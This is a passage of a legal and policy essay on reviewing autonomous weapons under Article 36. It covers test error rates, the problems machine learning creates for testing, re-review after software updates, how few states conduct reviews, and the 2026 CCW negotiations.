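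The figure of one in a thousand is arbitrary, since Article 36 contains no error rate. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, which Schmitt quoted, called for testing "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement. That is sensible, but someone still has to pick the number. One in a thousand is also not obviously strict. A weapon with that error rate that examined 10,000 passers-by would wrongly mark about ten of them as targets.

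There is disagreement about how well such a weapon must perform. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the rule of distinction, define autonomous weapons too broadly and misjudge the standard the weapons must meet. Arguably, an honest mistake about a target does not break the rule. A more lenient standard would reduce the number of trials needed, but the number would still be large. If the acceptable error rate were one in a hundred, testers would need 299 trials without an error for each setting, or about 306,000 for all 1,024.

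### What machine learning adds

The calculation counts the weapon's mistakes without examining how the weapon works internally. Testers can do better with software that engineers write rule by rule, because they can read the rules and work out which inputs might cause trouble. They lose much of this advantage with machine learning. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a machine-learning recognition system draws statistical conclusions rather than applying rules that derive properties from pixels, so testers can only evaluate it statistically, with test data that are "complete and representative of the target environment".

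An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed a system, much like Hagström's design space. The idea is common in research on self-driving cars, some of which *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites. A legal reviewer who approves a weapon only for certain places and conditions is in effect drawing the same kind of boundary. The boundary is harder to draw for a weapon than for a car because an enemy has good reason to look different from the test data, while most other drivers are not trying to confuse the car.

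Buchan describes several obstacles that machine learning creates for a reviewer, even one with good technical advice. The first is that developers often cannot explain why a system acts as it does. Tests may show that it distinguishes very well between combatants and civilians, but Buchan warns that without an explanation this "may be more luck than judgement".

A weapon that passes thorough testing may have succeeded for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. This is a more serious worry than luck, because a weapon with an error rate of one in a hundred would almost never get through 2,995 independent trials by chance. Suppose that all the soldiers in the test pictures carried large packs and none of the civilians did. The system could score perfectly by detecting packs, and then attack a family fleeing with its belongings. An explanation of how the system worked would have exposed this before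 the weapon left the test range. A reviewer can therefore do without an explanation where the tests closely match the planned use, but needs one much more when someone proposes to use the weapon anywhere else.

Training data cause a related problem. Buchan notes that they may be incomplete, limited, synthetic or biased, and the system may then act unpredictably in a new environment. If testers draw their test cases from the same data, the tests will have the same gaps and won't reveal them. A reviewer should therefore ask where the test data came from and who collected them, as well as how the system scored.

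Some systems also keep learning after deployment. Developers can stop a system's training before it enters service, so that the version in the field is the one they tested. If they let it keep learning, it may develop behaviour that did not exist when it was tested. Buchan adds that enemies may deliberately interfere with a system. That makes a low error rate in ordinary trials less informative, because those trials measure how often the weapon fails when nobody is trying to make it fail.

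Buchan concludes that technical experts bear a significant burden in convincing reviewers that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. This fits with Weizmann's reply to Schmitt. A reviewer can still limit or refuse a weapon that is hard to test, so the difficulty doesn't make review impossible, but it should make approvals narrower.

### When a changed system is new

Testers who find an error in ordinary software can usually correct the faulty line. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* explains that they can't do this with a machine-learning system, because nobody knows where in the network the error arose or which parameters to adjust to remove it alone. Developers may have to retrain the system, which can also change its response to images it used to recognise correctly. If that happens, the results of earlier trials no longer apply to the army's weapon.

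The law requires another review of a changed weapon only if the weapon counts as "new". Weizmann said that states must review modifications that could alter a weapon's capabilities or effects. Schmitt had taken a similar position the year before, reading the law to require review of "any significant modification". Buchan requires a new review only after a material change, and rejects the view that states must keep AI weapons under continuous review.

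Australia has moved towards continuous review. An earlier Australian Department of Defence instruction required legal review of a "new or materially modified" weapon before it entered service, which is close to Buchan's position. Australia's 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, extends the review of autonomous weapons to their whole life, including their time in service. Copeland describes the in-service stage as monitoring whether the weapon remains lawful while forces use it in armed conflict.

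Suppose an army has approved a drone that finds and attacks armoured vehicles without a human override. The enemy covers its vehicles with netting, and the drone starts to miss them. The developers retrain the recognition software on pictures of netted vehicles and send out an update. The airframe, the warhead and the list of permitted targets stay the same. The drone now finds the netted vehicles, but it might also attack farm trailers under tarpaulins.

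Weizmann's test clearly requires a review. The developers meant to alter the drone's capabilities, and the word "could" means the reviewer doesn't first have to prove that anything went wrong.

Buchan's test is harder to apply. By his reasoning, a lighter drone needs no new review because it functions as before. The update is better read as a material change, because the software decides what counts as an armoured vehicle, although someone could argue that the drone functions as before since it still attacks only armoured vehicles. With a smaller update, say a few hundred extra pictures, nobody can tell whether the change is material without testing the new version, so the reviewer would need much of the evidence for a review to decide whether to hold one.

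Under Australia's approach, the update would be scrutinised however small it was. Monitoring in service also catches changes in performance that a test based on modification can miss. When the enemy first put up its netting, the drone's performance changed without any modification to the drone. The same could happen if farmers in the area bought a new kind of tractor. An army that reviews a weapon again only after modifying it might not notice the change until the drone had destroyed a few tractors.

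The drawback is the amount of work, since the army would need about 575,000 trials a year if it ran the 47,920 in the middle row of the table after every monthly update. More realistically, it could rerun a large stored set of simulated cases each time, add live trials where the new version behaves differently from the old one, and send the results to the lawyer, who wouldn't need to look at the warhead again. This would keep Weizmann's low threshold for starting a review while making most reviews short. Buchan's idea of a material change could help decide which updates need a full review.

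None of this works well for a weapon that learns in the field, because it has no separate updates to review. Sanders and Copeland argue that such a weapon needs ongoing legal review to assess the changes it makes to how it operates. That is difficult if the weapon is out of contact, and by the time a lawyer sees a change, the weapon may already have acted on it. A reviewer could instead approve the weapon only on condition that its targeting software stays fixed between updates. The army would lose some of the benefit of a system that adapts quickly, but the drone it launched would be running the software it had tested.

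## How states carry out reviews and how others would change them

Thorough testing takes time, and a state may be reluctant to accept bad results about a weapon it has nearly finished. In the 2014 briefing, Weizmann recommended reviewing an autonomous weapon at several stages instead of once at the end. She also wanted each state to have a domestic review procedure and to involve experts from several disciplines. In 2006, the ICRC had given similar advice about weapons in general.

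### Early reviews and who conducts them

The argument for starting reviews early is partly political. Weizmann draws on a warning from Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, that once a state has spent a lot of money on a weapon, finding it illegal is politically hard. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. If a lawyer objects to a sketch, the ministry has to do some redesign, but by the time the weapon is finished, the lawyer may have to tell a minister that years of spending were wasted.

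An early review also lets the lawyer propose limits and tests as well as approve or reject the weapon. For a drone that hunts armoured vehicles, the lawyer could ask at the study stage for a limit on how long it searches. During development, the lawyer could list the farm and construction vehicles that testers should include in their trials, and before fielding could compare the results with the army's plans. But the early opinions have to stay provisional. If officials treat a favourable opinion on an early design as clearance, a later refusal becomes even harder, because the lawyers would have to reverse themselves.

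According to Weizmann, the United Kingdom and the United States were the only states known in 2014 to have policies on autonomous weapons, and both accepted that such weapons need legal review. The 2023 revision of the American directive kept its two reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding, but an update the White House ordered in 2026 could change them.

The UK government (2016) said its reviews assure commanders, soldiers, politicians, the public and allies that British weapons are lawful. In a passage that Buchan quotes, it promised a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. That would cover moving an unmodified automatic gun from an empty airstrip to a town, because its use would change.

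Buchan reads Article 36 as allowing a state to assign reviews to a standing committee, a temporary one or a single official. Even a battlefield commander could conduct a review, probably with a legal adviser. Most of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, accepted that such an adviser's opinion could replace a formal review. Buchan doubts this would work for complicated AI, because a commander in the field may lack the technical knowledge and be unable to consult the engineers. His doubt seems right, because much of the evidence is test data that a non-specialist would struggle to read.

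Weizmann calls for reviews to draw on several disciplines, which is hard to do with lawyers alone. The ICRC's 2006 guide lists legal, military, health, arms technology and environmental experts. Buchan adds that reviewers may have to consult the company that made the weapon.

That could be difficult for a state that buys from abroad. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said at the September 2026 talks that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. An importing state would then depend on whatever the seller agreed to disclose. It could make disclosure a condition of the contract, but a small buyer may lack the bargaining power. Its other option is to run its own trials, which is expensive for an army that wants only 50 drones.

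### How many states conduct reviews

Additional Protocol I has more than 170 members, but Buchan wrote in 2026 that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. He took the figure from Patrick Griffiths's article *Keeping Up with Conflict*, which The Strategist published in July 2019. No newer count seems to have replaced it.

The count includes both members and non-members of the Protocol. If the non-members include the United States and Israel, the count covers at most 17 of the Protocol's members, or about one in ten.

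Other evidence also suggests that few states review weapons. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2017) sent states a questionnaire and described the procedures of nine: the United States, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Norway and Sweden. According to the UK government, fourteen states were the main participants in a 2015 forum on weapons reviews. Neither number is a full count of the states that conduct reviews. SIPRI's list leaves out, for example, Australia and Denmark, which have written requirements for review, and Israel, which also conducts reviews. Some of the states at the forum may have come to learn how to start reviewing weapons.

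The true number is hard to know because Article 36 does not oblige a state to publish a review or announce that it has held one. Buchan accepts that states have legitimate security reasons for keeping reviews secret, but notes that secrecy leads to uneven rigour and to doubts about whether some states conduct them at all. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, in a passage reproduced in the ICRC guide, other parties can ask about a state's internal procedures. Norway could therefore ask how Germany organises its reviews, but it isn't clearly entitled to see what Germany concluded about a particular missile.

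A state's silence therefore does not prove that it held no review. On Buchan's reading, one official who checks each purchase could satisfy Article 36 without appearing in anyone's count. A count could also include a state that has an impressive written procedure but applies it carelessly. "Fewer than 20" is best read as the number of states whose practice outsiders know about. The number that actually hold reviews is probably higher, but it would have to be about five times as high for most members to be complying.

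### Sharing practice

The most modest proposals would have states share more information with one another. In 2020 France recommended that states exchange information about their review procedures and define best practices together to build confidence. Two years later, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper to the CCW talks that included good practices for legal reviews. The United States joined even though it does not consider itself legally bound to review weapons.

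Some states have since become more open. Buchan points to an expert meeting in March 2023 where states described how they conduct reviews. The University of Queensland published the meeting's report, and a second meeting followed in Sydney in 2024. Australia's April 2024 guide, which extends review throughout an autonomous weapon's life, is public, so a ministry with no procedure of its own could copy much of it.

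The main international handbook on weapons reviews is the ICRC's 2006 guide. In 2016 the UK government expected the ICRC to update its guidance that year, but no new edition appears to have come out. The ICRC has published its more recent views on autonomous weapons elsewhere.

Sharing review procedures helps most when a state wants to comply but does not know how. It takes little effort, and a state can explain which officials sit on its review committee without revealing a weapon's weaknesses. Sharing will do little about a government that would rather not ask whether its weapons are lawful. It also tells outsiders only how a state says it reviews weapons, not how strictly it reviewed a particular one.

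### Changing what the reviewer asks

Damian Copeland's functional approach goes further, because it changes the review itself. Since autonomous software takes over some of the tasks a soldier would perform, Copeland would have the reviewer examine those tasks one by one. In outline, the approach works like this:

1. The reviewer lists what the weapon will do without a person, such as navigating, searching an area, recognising a target and striking it.
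2. The reviewer picks out the tasks that humanitarian law would regulate if a soldier performed them. Recognising a military objective is one of them, and ordinary navigation usually isn't.
3. For each of these tasks, the reviewer identifies the relevant rule and decides how well the weapon must perform to comply with it.
4. Testers measure the weapon against that standard in the conditions where the army expects to use it.
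5. If the weapon falls short, the state restricts its use, changes the design, gives the task back to a person or rejects the weapon.

Suppose the anti-armour drone recognises tanks reliably but cannot tell when a crew is surrendering. Reviewers could miss that failure if they looked only at an overall accuracy score, but they should find it if they reviewed each task. The state could then require an operator to watch for surrender and call off the strike if the crew gives up. The drone would no longer be autonomous in Weizmann's sense, because a human could override it, but it might be lawful to use.

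The third step is the hardest because the law gives no error rate to aim for. Critics who think the law requires a human to make certain judgments would also object to the fourth, because no test score could show that a machine is allowed to make them. Even so, the approach is better than asking whether "the weapon" complies, because the state has to write down which decisions it has handed to software. That record is useful whether or not the critics are right.

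Reviews of cyber weapons offer another model. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, uses them to examine which AI tools need review and when a system that learns should be reviewed again. The comparison makes sense because both kinds of software can change after a lawyer has approved them. However, the *Tallinn Manual* experts' willingness to accept an adviser's opinion is a reason for care, because a shortcut that suits a small program written for one operation may not suit a weapon that an army will use for years.

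*Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, urged states to ban fully autonomous weapons and to review technologies and components that could lead to them, from the start of development through testing. States would then review a recognition program before anyone had attached it to a missile. This would create a lot of work, because they would also be reviewing programs that might never be used in a weapon, such as one that ends up in a camera that only counts vehicles.

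### Checking the reviewers

None of these changes would let an outsider check a review's result. In a briefing paper for CCW delegates, the campaign group Article 36 (2016) objected that reviews have no international oversight or agreed standards, and that states have no duty to share the results. The group welcomed efforts to improve reviews and get more states to hold them, but warned that separate national reviews could be narrow and reach inconsistent answers.

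Publishing information about reviews would deal with part of this complaint. A state could at least announce that it had reviewed a weapon, and when. It could also publish the conditions of the approval, but these may help an enemy. For example, if an army announces that it has not approved its drone for use in fog, the enemy could choose to move in fog.

An independent body could avoid that problem by examining the test data in confidence. An international body seems unlikely in the near future, because states are reluctant to share source code even with their customers. A national body is more realistic, such as a security-cleared panel outside the defence ministry. It could check whether the lawyers saw the test results and whether troops were told the approved limits. The panel would have less reason than the ministry to protect money already spent, the pressure Sassòli warned about,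 but other states would still have to trust its findings.

### Whether better reviews would be enough

These proposals matter more if reviews are the main safeguard against unlawful autonomous weapons. Some states think national reviews could be the basis for addressing concerns about autonomous weapons. Russia takes a broader version of this position. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, it argued that existing law fully applies, that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript).

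Relying on existing law has some merit. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues* (2025) accepts that a rigorous review should already lead to many of the limits the ICRC wants in a treaty. It also reports that forces use most autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, and that operators supervise almost all of them in real time. States have adopted these restraints without a treaty on autonomous weapons. A review can also set conditions suited to a particular weapon, which is difficult in a treaty that more than a hundred governments have to accept.

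The ICRC nevertheless concludes, much as the NGO Article 36 did in 2016, that reviews are no substitute for internationally agreed limits. Its best reason is that states disagree about what existing law requires. Suppose two competent reviewers assess a drone that targets people. One thinks it can be lawful in an empty border zone, and the other thinks the danger to wounded or surrendering soldiers rules it out. Both could do their work honestly, publish everything and still disagree. Better procedures would make the disagreement easier to see, but only an agreed rule would settle it. Austria made a similar point at the September meeting when it warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

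The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows what such rules might add. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example is a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. An autonomous weapon sent to destroy the bus might strike after it had returned to civilian use. A reviewer applying current law could try to manage that risk with a short time limit, but the ICRC's rule would prohibit targeting the bus with an autonomous weapon at all.

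The history of landmines gives some support to those who favor a treaty. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, and most banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Article 36 was in force for nearly all of that time, but the ban was still needed. The comparison is imperfect because the duty to review applies to new weapons, and armies already owned many of those mines. The history suggests that general rules can leave a serious problem unsolved, but it is weaker evidence that reviews fail when states conduct them.

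A treaty on autonomous weapons would still depend on reviews. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. Without an international inspectorate, the same national reviewers would have to decide whether a particular weapon was prohibited, using the same test data. If only 20 or so states conduct reviews, many parties to the treaty could not reliably tell whether they were complying. Supporters of a treaty therefore also have reason to support better reviews. A state that relies on reviews alone has to explain why so few states conduct them.

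### The 2026 conference

The CCW's expert group spent three years drafting possible elements of an agreement. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provided that states "should" conduct legal reviews when they study, develop, acquire or adopt lethal autonomous weapons. They should also review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. That threshold is higher than Weizmann's, which covers any modification that could alter a weapon's capabilities or effects. The draft encouraged states to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, so it would have left most reviews as hidden as they are now.

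States party to Additional Protocol I already have a duty to review weapons, so saying that they "should" do so could look like a step backwards. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that participants in a January consultation objected to presenting reviews as recommendations instead of obligations. The group's chair described the same difficulty with another paragraph, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties.

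Judging by Turkey's statement on the last day of the September session, the paragraph on legal reviews used "must" by then. But Turkey, which has not joined the Protocol, said it understood the word to reflect only each state's existing obligations, and did not accept that the text described customary law. On that reading, the stronger word restates the duty of states bound by Article 36 without adding any obligation for other states. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

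The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva in November but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). They gave experts two years to draw up rules and left open whether those rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

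For legal reviews, the wording matters most to states outside the Protocol. If the United States, Israel and Turkey joined a binding text that required every party to review its autonomous weapons, they could take on a treaty duty they do not have under Article 36. Even a binding text would not add that duty if it only restated each state's existing obligations.
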